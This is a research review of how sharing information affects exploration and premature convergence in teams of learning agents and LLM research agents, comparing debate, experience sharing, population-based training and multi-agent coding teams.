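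Other results favour discussion. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), denser links between agents raised average accuracy but also helped confident errors spread. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a model in which discussion can beat voting even if most agents are wrong at first, as long as agents voice disagreement often enough.

### Following the majority

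In the copying models, an agent switches only to a solution with a higher score, so a group never loses the best solution it has found. A debating group can lose it, because its agents can switch to a worse answer. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), agents discussed medical questions, and those that held a correct minority answer switched to the majority's answer in more than half of cases. On one set of exam questions, they switched only 5 to 19 percentage points less often than agents whose minority answer was wrong.

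If agents copied their best-performing peer, a correct answer held by only one agent would spread to everyone, but in a debate, pressure from the majority tends to eliminate it. The conformity rule in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations is no closer to a debate than best-peer copying is, because their agents adopted the popular solution only if it beat their own.

The wording of these conversations also suggests deference. Chen and colleagues found that in about 61 percent of discussions with a leader, the other agents opened their replies with phrases of agreement such as "Building on", while phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1 percent. Agents also seem to defer most when they are least sure. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model tended to conform most on the tasks it found hardest, where an independent answer might be most valuable.

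Giving way to the majority can still be reasonable. In the example with five agents, suppose four give one answer and the fifth gives the other. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 77 percent of the time, so the fifth agent should switch unless it has a good reason not to. Choi and colleagues raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds of full debate from about 71 to 76 percent, nearly as high as with an independent vote, by making agents adopt the previous round's majority answer 30 percent of the time. The argument for switching is weaker for copies of one model, which often make the same mistakes, and for later rounds, when agents have already influenced each other.

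The medical study found that consultation changed accuracy on the exam questions by less than one percentage point but removed much of the disagreement between agents, which had been a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. A clinic that refers a case to a doctor whenever the agents disagree would therefore do better to record the agents' answers before they consult each other.

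## Learning agents that share experience or policies during training

The debating agents changed their answers but not their parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for how well they turn out, and adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Information from its peers during training can therefore affect everything the agent does afterwards.

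Agents that share experience train on their peers' records of actions and rewards as well as their own. An agent that copies parameters replaces its own network with a copy of a peer's. Agents that train a common policy all act using the same set of parameters, which is trained on experience from all of them.

Copying parameters is closest to copying a string on an NK landscape. When agent B copied 110, it lost 001, and a learner that copies a peer's parameters likewise replaces its own policy with the peer's, until further training changes it. If A instead sends B a record that 110 scores 0.70, B keeps 001 and also learns about 110. Learners also generalise from the data they receive, so two learners that train on the same records can end up with different policies. But a learner that trains mostly on its peers' records may become like them and, unlike the agents in the copying models, can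 forget how to do something it once did well.

### SAPIENS

Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022), in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, introduced a method called SAPIENS and used it to test shared experience directly in groups of ten deep Q-learning agents. Each agent uses a small neural network to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring, and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent stores its experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. After an episode (one attempt at the task), an agent may send a random batch of experiences to its neighbours, which add them to their own buffers.

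The tasks resemble Little Alchemy 2, with higher rewards for items further along a path. The first has a single path. The second has two paths that each lead to a local optimum, and the best solution is to leave both after two items and combine the results, which opens a third path. The third has ten paths, one of which is best. The table shows the share of trials in which at least one agent found the optimal solution.

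| | Single path | Merging paths | Ten paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Pairs with occasional visits | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| Ring | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Small world | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Full network | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Full sharing failed completely on both tasks with local optima, as the prediction suggests. The pairs did best, but their lead over isolated agents on the merging paths was not statistically significant, and Nisioti and colleagues had tuned the visits for that task. (The paper's text gives the pairs' success rate on that task as 65 percent instead of 75.)

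The isolated groups may have done worse than expected. A single agent solved the merging paths in 30 percent of trials. At that rate, at least one of ten independent agents would succeed 97 percent of the time, far above the 40 percent in the table. Either the success rates are very noisy or the two conditions differed in some other way.

On the single path, sharing did not speed up the first discovery of the solution. The first agent to find it took about 311,000 steps in the fully connected network and 236,000 in isolation, a difference that could be due to chance. But the rest of the connected group followed within about 51,000 steps, while isolated agents needed around 600,000. Sharing therefore improved the mean much more than the best result.

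Nisioti and colleagues measured variety by counting the distinct experiences in each agent's buffer and in all ten buffers combined. On the single path, agents in the full network had the most varied individual buffers, but their combined buffer was the least varied because they had all seen much the same things. On the merging paths, the full network's combined buffer was also much less varied than that of isolated agents.

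On the ten paths, however, isolated agents had the lowest combined variety, so sharing increased it. Perhaps agents were quicker to try another path once they had learned from their peers how one turned out. Even with more varied experience, the full network never found the best path.

The best pattern of visits also depended on the task. On the merging paths, long visits worked well, but frequent short visits spread information so fast that groups settled on a local optimum. On the ten paths, frequent short visits were best. When the researchers instead alternated isolation with full contact, 100 episodes apart followed by 10 together worked best on both tasks. Breaks in contact had a similar effect on people in Bernstein and colleagues' study.

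### Too much and too little shared experience

In a further test, agents moved around a small grid collecting diamonds. An easy route to the left was worth 2 points in total and a harder one to the right was worth 5, and an agent that chose one side couldn't turn back. Small isolated groups missed the better route in about half of the trials. Partially connected groups found it at all three sizes tested (6, 10 and 20 agents). The fully connected group of 20 settled on the left route even though some of its members had found the right one early in training.

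Nisioti and colleagues then varied how much the 20 agents shared. Agents sent batches of 1, 6 or 36 experiences, after 35, 70 or 100 percent of episodes. The full network performed worse with batches of 36, however often agents sent them, but did well with small batches sent after every episode. The pairs found the better route in almost every setting, but occasionally failed when agents sent single experiences after only 35 or 70 percent of episodes. Nisioti and colleagues explain that in these cases agents received too little information to escape local optima they had reached on their own.

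The full network may have failed because each agent received so much data from the others. With batches of 36 shared after every episode, an agent in the full network receives 19 × 36 = 684 experiences from others and collects at most 14 of its own, about 2 percent of the total. An agent in a pair receives only 36. With batches of 6, an agent in the full network receives 114, more than the pairs ever received, and the full network still did well. The number of links might therefore matter less than the balance between an agent's own experience and everyone else's.

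### A random network of 1,000 agents

Adjodah, Calacci and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Communication Topologies Between Learning Agents in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested networks of agents using evolution strategies. In this method, each agent tries a small random change to its parameters, and the group then moves towards the changes that earned high rewards. Normally the method combines all the agents' results in one central set of parameters, which amounts to a full network. They instead gave each agent its own parameters and let it learn only from the agents it was linked to, with a random half of all possible links present.

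With 1,000 agents, the random network scored higher than the fully connected one on all five simulated movement tasks. The gains ranged from 10 percent, on a task where the fully connected network scored 4,496, to 799 percent, on a task where it scored 762. On another task, 1,000 agents in a random network did about as well as 3,000 in a fully connected one.

This result doesn't clearly support slow sharing, because information spread very fast in both networks. Each agent in the random network had about 500 links, which gives an average path length of about 1.5. In 80 percent of rounds, every agent also copied the best agent's parameters. Adjodah and colleagues suggest that random links helped by making the agents' updates more varied. They support this with an upper bound on the variance of the updates, but the bound doesn't show how much the updates actually varied.

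Smaller updates are another possible explanation for the gain. The formula adds up the contributions of an agent's linked peers but divides by the total number of agents, so removing half the links also roughly halves each step. Control runs showed that neither copying the best agent nor having separate parameters explained the gain. But the researchers used the same learning rate, which scales each step, for both networks, so the difference in step size remained.

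### Copying the best learner's parameters

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a widely used form of parameter copying. The members of a population train separately with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Periodically, weak members copy the parameters and hyperparameters of strong ones, then change the hyperparameters slightly at random. In the mathematical account in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), the copied parameters also start out identical to the originals, and only the hyperparameters mutate.

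*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with isolation over a long period. 32 agents were trained to control simulated bodies, and every million steps the worst eight became copies of the best eight. In the isolated baseline, a random search, 32 agents trained with randomly chosen hyperparameters and never copied each other. The table gives the typical score of the best agent over seven runs. The last column shows a new version that copies at four different frequencies.

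| | Copying, 50 million steps | Isolated, 50 million | Copying, 1 billion | Isolated, 1 billion | Four speeds, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 | 9,545 |

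At 50 million steps, copying led on three of the five tasks, though usually by a small margin. After a billion steps, it was behind on four. On Walker2D, the copying population hardly improved after its fast start, while the best isolated agent more than doubled its score. This early gain and later loss matches the prediction from Lazer and Friedman's model, and it appears when the best result is compared against the right baseline.

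Selection is short-sighted because it favors the agents with the highest current scores. An agent with a low learning rate refines what it already does, which raises its score quickly but makes it less likely to discover anything better. Agents with higher learning rates fall behind and are replaced by copies of the low-rate agent before their exploration can raise their scores. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) made the same point, noting that good hand-set schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training.

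Copying also removes variety. Suppose one agent and its copies always rank highest, and each of the top eight replaces one of the bottom eight. The number of agents descended from the first then grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32, which is the whole population, in six rounds. A billion steps contain a thousand such rounds. Real rankings fluctuate, which slows this down.

To separate the two problems, Doulazmi and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters and let agents copy only parameters. Copying could still do worse than isolation, but it did better on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. The large loss on Walker2D in the table therefore seems to come from the selection of hyperparameters. Agents there got stuck because they copied hyperparameters, which control how they learn. The NK model leaves out this kind of convergence.

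Later versions were meant to make selection less greedy. PB2 chooses new hyperparameters with a statistical model instead of at random, but it also fell behind isolated agents in the long run, though it was designed for smaller populations. The 2021 method uses subpopulations and evaluates some of them by how fast they improve instead of by their current scores.

Doulazmi and colleagues split the population into four groups of eight agents, with copying every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps depending on the group. If an agent from a slower group outperformed a weak agent in a faster one, the weak agent copied its parameters and hyperparameters. Agents in slower groups copied only parameters from faster ones, so a low learning rate that brought quick gains couldn't spread to them. This version had the highest score on all five tasks. It did worse without exchange between the groups, or when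 hyperparameters moved in both directions. Even in a single population, copying less often usually beat not copying at all, although the best interval differed between tasks.

### Language models that train on each other's answers

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a language model's answers even without any sharing between agents. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews evidence that this training makes a single answer more likely to be right but can make it less likely that any of several attempts is right.

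In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on arithmetic, logic and other puzzles. In each of 2,000 rounds, every copy trained on eight questions with eight answers each. Some of these questions and answers came from the other copies. The table gives the reward summed over all copies and rounds. The last column, calculated from the set-up, gives the minimum share of its peers' questions that each copy trained on.

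| Share of external data | Total reward | Share of peers' questions used |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 562 | 0% |
| 25% | 854 | 5% |
| 50% | 1,093 | 14% |
| 75% | 946 | 43% |

Rewards were highest when half the data came from peers. When 75 percent did, rewards rose and fell sharply as the models learned and forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that weak models' answers held strong models back, and that the shared pool got worse because each model contributed so little to it. At that level of sharing, the models were also training on much of the same data. But nobody measured whether their answers became more alike, so this isn't clear evidence of premature convergence.

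The benefit of sharing is uncertain too. Before drawing from the pool, models removed questions on which all the answers had earned the same reward, since these give no training signal under the method used. The isolated models had no such filter. Amico and colleagues also dropped a separate reward for correct formatting because sharing spread the right format almost immediately. If the isolated models also trained without that reward, part of their deficit may come from learning the format more slowly. However, models with 50 percent external data wrote half as many answers themselves, so sharing also saved computation.

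In a public trial with thousands of participants and no filter, Qwen2.5-0.5B again did better with sharing than alone after about 175 rounds. The stronger Qwen3-0.6B did about equally well with or without sharing.

What models share may matter more than how much. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained two different Qwen models side by side on mathematics problems and compared three kinds of sharing:

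- When the models pooled all their answers, average accuracy fell below that of models trained alone. The stronger model's choice of words also became less varied.
- When they shared only reward statistics, they stayed close to models trained alone, or slightly above them.
- When a model received a peer's correct answer only to a problem on which all its own attempts had failed, it did best. The two models finished 1.0 and 3.8 percentage points above models trained alone, and their choice of words stayed at least as varied.

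The third rule resembles the one in Almirall and Tucci's simulations, where firms copied only once they were stuck. The result for reward statistics also somewhat supports Ann and colleagues' suspicion that scores are safer to share than full solutions. But Liu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Differences between models can help or hurt. The third rule's gains were largest for a pair from different families, Llama and Ministral, at 10 to 30 points on several sets of questions. Some of this gain may again be due to formatting, since a right answer in the wrong format counted as wrong. But models have trouble learning from answers they would hardly ever write themselves. When Liu and colleagues pooled answers without correcting for this, one model's final accuracy was 58 percent instead of 69. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in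 Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that too much diversity between policies can make training less stable and less efficient.

### One policy for the whole team

A common policy is the most complete form of sharing, and it can perform poorly when agents need to behave differently. In *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a single policy got worse as a task required more distinct behaviours, while separate policies did not, and larger networks didn't close the gap. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that also share a replay buffer. Each agent's exploration changes the others' environment, so the common network receives conflicting signals, and cooperation can collapse.

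Agents that share a policy can still act differently, because the policy responds to what each agent has seen. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model to search a branching maze for an exit. Each copy explored its own version of the same maze and decided when to send or read messages. They all saw the doors in the same order, so without communication they tended to retrace the same paths.

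The whole team earned a reward if any member found the exit, minus a small penalty for the tokens used. Since everyone benefits from one member's discovery, this shared reward removes the social dilemma that Mason described in the oil game. Jha and colleagues found that cooperation broke down with individual rewards. Teams trained on the shared reward cut repeated work by nearly half. They also beat equal numbers of independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points, with the same budgets for training and searching.

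So copies of one model can learn to use shared information to spread out. But the maze made this easier, because its rooms have no scores that could attract the whole team to a mediocre place, and a message about a dead end only rules out part of the search. If some dead ends gave a small reward, the same teams would have to choose between exploiting that reward and exploring further, which is the choice that traps agents on a rugged landscape.

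## Research-agent teams compared with and without sharing

Research agents may work on one program for hours or days. Their parameters usually stay fixed, so they learn from each other only by reading each other's work. Teams of these agents resemble the groups in the copying models, since each agent can hold a complete solution with a visible score. Several experiments from 2026 tested teams that share information against agents that don't.

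### Removing messages, then files

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, built a team of nine Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. Six run experiments, and three analysts study the results and propose what to try next. All nine share the best program so far, a log of every experiment, a list of dead ends and a forum where they criticise each other's plans. They divide themselves into smaller teams that pursue different directions, and can regroup when progress stops.

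Gao and colleagues then removed parts of this system. In one version, agents kept the shared files and could post proposals and results, but couldn't comment or discuss. In another, they kept the files and discussion but worked in predefined teams that could not regroup. In the third, they couldn't see each other's work. The first three tasks in the table are biomedical predictions, where higher scores are better. In the fourth, agents improve the training of a small language model, and the score measures the model's error in predicting new text, so lower scores are better.

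| | Full system | No discussion | Fixed teams | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that block a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Binding to plasma proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on every task. Compared with no sharing, sharing files without discussion improved the result on two tasks and worsened it on the other two. Most of these scores come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences. When Gao and colleagues ran the full system three times on the heart-channel task, it averaged 0.853, the same score as the agents without sharing.

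In the language-model task, each experiment is a five-minute training run, and the original program scores 0.998. The full system ran 71 experiments and the agents without sharing only 50, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the full system had already reached 0.9777 by about experiment 45. Random variation is also unlikely to explain the difference. Repeating a configuration with a new random seed gave a standard deviation of about 0.0007, and the worst of three runs of the full system still reached 0.9795.

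A bigger problem is that each isolated agent ran only about eight experiments, because the six agents split the 50 between them. A single agent that ran all 50 itself reached 0.9790, well ahead of the best of the six, and after 83 experiments it reached 0.9773, level with the full system. The isolated version also had no analysts, and removing just the analysts from the sharing team worsened its score to 0.9817. So the result supports the claim that sharing speeds early gains, but it doesn't show where the isolated agents would have ended up with more time.

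Five of the six isolated agents found the same first improvement within two experiments, which was to halve the amount of text processed in each training step. None had seen another's work, so sharing can't explain the agreement. Gao and colleagues estimate that duplicated work used about a third of the budget. The agents then tried different approaches, but without shared files they couldn't combine their findings. The isolated people in Bernstein and colleagues' route-planning experiment were similarly unable to use the variety in their solutions.

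Sharing didn't guarantee progress either. The version with fixed teams kept pace with the full system for about ten experiments, then stalled. Its score after 71 experiments was 0.9833, no better than that of the agents without sharing. Its agents had evidence against their teams' hypotheses but couldn't move to other teams. When Gao and colleagues gave the agents the full system's starting teams and still prevented regrouping, the score was 0.9794. These agents settled too early despite having plenty of information, and the ability to regroup seems to have mattered about as much as access to shared information.

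On a task about how mutations affect a viral protein, the score fell as the team grew, from 0.874 with two agents to 0.835 with four, 0.670 with nine and 0.506 with fourteen. Frequent copying also worked best in small groups in Fontanari's simulations, but in a real team, difficulty coordinating could produce the same pattern.

### Teams that start behind and finish ahead

Lazer and Friedman's well-connected groups led early but later fell behind. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They compared isolated agents with teams of identical agents that had a shared log, a scoreboard and no assigned roles. Every agent ran on the same model and had the same resources.

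| Task | Team | Limit | Best isolated result | Team result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | 3 × Sonnet 4.6 | Number of moves | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | 5 × Sonnet 4.6 | Number of moves | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing, share of area filled | 3 × Sonnet 4.6 | 3 hours | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing, share of area filled | 4 × Sonnet 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Packing, share of area filled | 4 × Opus 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.893 | 0.922 |
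| Compression, bytes (lower is better) | 4 × GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 hours | 3,160 | 1,957 |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. In the packing task, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into a small rectangle. In the compression task, they make the smallest program that still recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy.

The isolated-agent baselines are strong. For ARC-AGI-3, Park and colleagues ran 64 isolated agents on each game and calculated how often the best of three or five would succeed. In the three-hour packing test, they compared the best of 60 isolated agents with the best of 20 teams of three, so both sides had 60 agents. In the 72-hour comparisons, the isolated side had 12 agents and the teams had eight in total, but these results are less certain because each rests on only two teams.

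In the compression task, the team trailed the isolated agents for about the first hour. In the games, the isolated agents led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Reading and writing messages takes effort that helps only later. On two games, Park and colleagues gave each of five team members only a fifth of the normal number of moves, and the team did worse than one agent with the same total number of moves. By the end of the full-length games, the teams had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of isolated agents. But matching a team of five would have taken 33 isolated agents, writing 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

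Park and colleagues explain the late advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task requires ten improvements in a row, and one agent needs an hour on average to find each, with exponentially distributed waiting times. In a team of four that shares, whoever finds the next improvement first passes it to the others, so each step takes 15 minutes on average and the whole task takes 2.5 hours. If the four agents work in isolation, each has to find all ten improvements itself, and the fastest needs about 7 hours on average.

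The model also allows for lost variety. If the four team members split into two pairs that duplicate each other's search, the team needs 5 hours, which is still faster than isolation. If all four search identically, it needs 10 hours, which is slower. With these numbers, isolation is faster only if the team loses almost all its variety.

But the model has no local optima, because the time to the next improvement depends only on how many improvements the team already has, not on which solution it holds. A higher score therefore always means less work remaining, much as on a landscape with a single peak, where the NK models also predict no late loss from sharing.

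The games fit this assumption fairly well because, as in Little Alchemy 2, an agent loses nothing by reading how a peer cleared level 3. The gains were also concentrated, with all the complete solutions by teams of five coming from four of the 25 games. The team solved one of these games in 65 percent of trials, while none of the 64 isolated agents solved it. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on these games, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to them.

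A team working on packing and compression programs could more easily get stuck on an inferior approach, and Park and colleagues tried to prevent this. They instructed each agent to start with a distinct approach, to adopt a peer's approach only when it was clearly better, and to keep at least one meaningful variation even then. A team that shared without these instructions might do worse.

In the compression run, the four agents began with different kinds of classifier. When one agent produced a 5,329-byte program with a network that reuses the same filters nine times, the other three adopted the design within ten minutes. They then improved different parts of it. Later, one agent had a 1,993-byte program when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. Under the best-peer rule, it would have switched to the better program. Here it was free to keep its own network, which it combined with a peer's final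 layer to reach 1,959 bytes. Another agent then cut two more bytes.

So these agents quickly converged on one architecture and then copied parts, as Almirall and Tucci's firms did. One of the abandoned designs might have led to something smaller, but the isolated agents were free to pursue other designs and all finished between roughly 3,000 and 5,000 bytes.

Communication did not help on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computing tasks in which agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is any good. Pairs of communicating agents solved 60.7 percent of the tasks, while at least one of two isolated agents succeeded on 62.4 percent. The difference is small, and the isolated pair had two chances to be right because each agent gave its own final answer, while the team gave only one. Still, the result fits the debate results, where agents without visible scores could abandon a correct answer.

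Ann and colleagues had found harm from reading full solutions even with visible scores, but only in teams of different models and over a few rounds. When a model saw several proposals and had to combine them, it copied the best one at least 80 percent of the time on five of seven tasks, which is close to best-peer copying. On one task, GPT-4o produced the same simple answer every time, and the other models' proposals disappeared once that answer was visible. Park and colleagues' agents all ran on one model and had much longer to build on what they copied.

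### Stuck on one's own history

An agent that works for a long time can get stuck on its own ideas as well as its peers'. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, tested a remedy with agents running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They gave one agent, four isolated agents and a team of four the same total budget, $20 or $40 per run. The team members could read each other's programs and scores but didn't exchange messages. Three times during a run, the system applied the remedy by deleting every agent's conversation and every program except the team's best, then restarting all four agents from that program.

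| Mean of three runs | One agent | Four isolated agents | Team with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Grid puzzle | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Code for a simulated chip (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The team did best on all four tasks, but it differed from the isolated agents in both communication and forgetting. A further experiment on the contest task helps separate their effects. Tan and colleagues took groups that had stopped making much progress and gave each agent 30 more proposals, either with its history intact or after forgetting. The final column is calculated from the starting score and the average gain.

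| | Starting score (thousands) | Gain with history | Gain after forgetting | Score after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 881 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 920 |
| Four isolated agents | 984 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 1,053 |
| Communicating team | 952 | 1.4% | 9.2% | 1,040 |

With their histories intact, all three groups had nearly stopped improving, including those that had never seen a peer's work, so on this task an agent's own history was enough to cause the plateau. Forgetting helped all three groups and cost little more than half as much, because each step costs more as the conversation gets longer.

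Tan and colleagues emphasise that the communicating team gained most from forgetting, but it started from a lower score than the isolated agents and finished slightly below them. The team's gain had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points over three runs, so this experiment gives no clear evidence that communication helped. Communication may have helped on the grid puzzle, where the team was 13 percent ahead of the isolated agents at equal cost before the first deletion. On the contest task, the team was slightly behind at that point.

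The agents' search narrowed over time. On the contest task, their edits typically shrank from 100 lines or more to 30 or fewer. On the chip task, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, almost always after declaring that they had reached a plateau. One declared 1,710 cycles the practical limit, but it later reached 1,644, and the team with forgetting reached 1,077.

The NK models don't include this kind of narrowing or its cure, forgetting. Forgetting puts all four agents on the same program, which would immediately remove all variety in Lazer and Friedman's model. Yet over the next ten proposals, these agents made a median edit of 40 lines, compared with 6 for agents that kept their histories. Cai and colleagues' fork-and-flush method, which clears the conversation but keeps the files, had a similar benefit. When agents can rewrite a whole program, the variety among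 their current solutions may be a poor guide to how widely they will search next.

The effect wears off as new history builds up. In the main contest runs, the team's score rose by 11.2 percent in the round after the first deletion, 4.8 percent after the second and 1.7 percent after the third. Some of this decline is expected as programs get closer to the best possible score.

In one chip run, a peer's work helped an agent cross a valley. The team was at 1,201 cycles when it forgot its history. One agent then tried a new way of reading data. Its first attempt was slower, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the starting point. The agent then read a peer's program, borrowed a small trick and reached 1,136 cycles. An agent that always returned to the best visible program would have given up the new method after the first attempt.

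Tan and colleagues delete information about failures, which seems to conflict with the evidence for sharing it. Au and colleagues' agents repeated far fewer bugs when they had a shared list of failures, and Gao and colleagues' agents used one to avoid dead ends. The findings may concern different kinds of failure. A note that a setting crashes the software stays true, but a note that an idea failed may describe only one bad implementation of it. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* lets an agent retry a dead end if it explains what is different this time, which seems a sensible compromise. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, in which parallel workers exchange conclusions but each keeps its own best program, and an optional reset periodically clears their histories.

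### Specialised roles

Giving agents different roles could keep them from all following the same finding. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements of four agents on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics processors. Each agent had one hour. The table gives the running time of the final code in milliseconds, so lower is better.

| Model and task | No sharing | Sharing | Sharing with roles |
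|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

All three arrangements failed to produce correct code on one of the eight pairings, Luna on L3P10. Sharing alone beat no sharing in five of the other seven. Using geometric means, sharing alone cut Astra's running times by about 10 percent and raised Luna's by about 10 percent. Sharing with roles was best in all seven and cut running times by about 18 percent overall. If the three arrangements were equally good, the chance of one chosen in advance coming first in all seven would be about 1 in 2,000.

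The reason roles helped is less clear. Each role came with its own research orientation, background knowledge and procedures, so roles gave the agents extra knowledge and guidance as well as different starting points. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how varied the agents' approaches were, and they didn't test a group with roles but without sharing, which might have done just as well. They also didn't repeat the runs to estimate the uncertainty, and they didn't match total computation across the groups.

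The full system has another safeguard against the whole team pursuing one idea. A leader agent can pass a well-supported finding to any member who might need it, but it brings in at most one extra agent to work on an unsolved problem. Zhou and colleagues reason that telling every agent about a failure may draw them all into the same uncertain diagnosis.

### Tasks that divide well or badly

Whether a team helps at all also depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the kind of team, agents worked in isolation, debated with each other, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator and also communicated directly with each other. Each team had the same total step limit as the single agent.

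On financial analysis, every kind of team beat the single agent, by 57 to 81 percent. One agent could search the news while another read company filings. On a planning task in which agents craft items in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. In a team, a coordinator assigned these steps to different agents, and their messages used up much of the budget. Differences on the other four task sets were smaller or mixed. On software repairs, for instance, all the teams did slightly worse than one agent.

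The isolated teams did worst on the planning task and worst of the four kinds of team on financial analysis. This doesn't show that sharing would beat a proper isolated baseline, because Kim and colleagues only joined the isolated agents' outputs together, whereas Park and colleagues picked the best one. The study shows that extra agents help when work can proceed in parallel, but it provides little evidence on whether agents that each pursue a complete solution will converge too early.

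### How close these studies come to the late loss

Two of these studies were too short to show a late loss. Gao and colleagues' isolated agents had about eight experiments each, and Zhou and colleagues' agents had an hour. Tan and colleagues' runs were long enough for everyone to plateau, but they didn't run a team that communicated but didn't forget for the whole budget on all four tasks.

Park and colleagues' longest runs come closest to testing whether teams that share information fall behind isolated agents later on, and they are evidence against it. After 72 or 96 hours, the isolated agents had levelled off below the teams. Gao and colleagues' full system also kept improving. Over 93 more experiments, it accepted seven changes that improved its program's score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, while a single agent found no improvement in 100. However, that comparison did not include a team of isolated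 agents, and both papers' systems were designed to keep agents working in different directions.

None of these studies varied ruggedness while keeping the agents and the budget the same. Researchers could do this with Brackbill and Centola's method by giving agents a smooth and a rugged version of the same data-science problem. They would also need teams that mix different models. In all the comparisons of sharing by Gao, Park, Tan, Zhou and their colleagues, every member of a team ran on the same model, so these teams may have had little variety for sharing to reduce.

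## What records of working agent teams show

A log of what each agent read and wrote, and when, can help explain how the members of a team came to be doing the same thing. If two agents in a log submit the same change, it could have happened in at least three ways:

- One agent copied the other's solution.
- Both agents chose the same step independently.
- Both were stuck behind a common obstacle, such as a bug that stopped all further work.

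The NK simulations model convergence only through copying. More timely sharing can reduce duplicate choices, because an agent that knows what a peer is working on can do something else. It does little about an obstacle the agents share, which remains until someone removes it or works around it.

### Two features, each written twice

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a case from CORAL, an existing system in which agents choose their own experiments and share a log of attempts and notes. Four agents were rewriting expat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language. The table follows two of them, A and B. Each attempt starts from the code of an earlier attempt, called its parent.

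| Hours into the run | Agent | Attempt | Parent | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | A | 97 | 92 | Reject undeclared prefixes | 8.42 |
| 2.82 | A | 101 | 97 | Reject duplicate attribute names | 8.74 |
| 2.85 | B | 102 | 97 | Reject duplicate attribute names | 8.74 |
| 2.99 | A | 104 | 101 | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |
| 3.03 | B | 107 | 102 | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |

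B started from a copy of A's attempt 97, the best so far. Both agents then decided to reject duplicate attribute names, and B submitted its version two minutes after A. The two versions were nearly identical, down to the name of a helper function, but B had not copied this step. It had read the log only once, at the start of its session, before A submitted.

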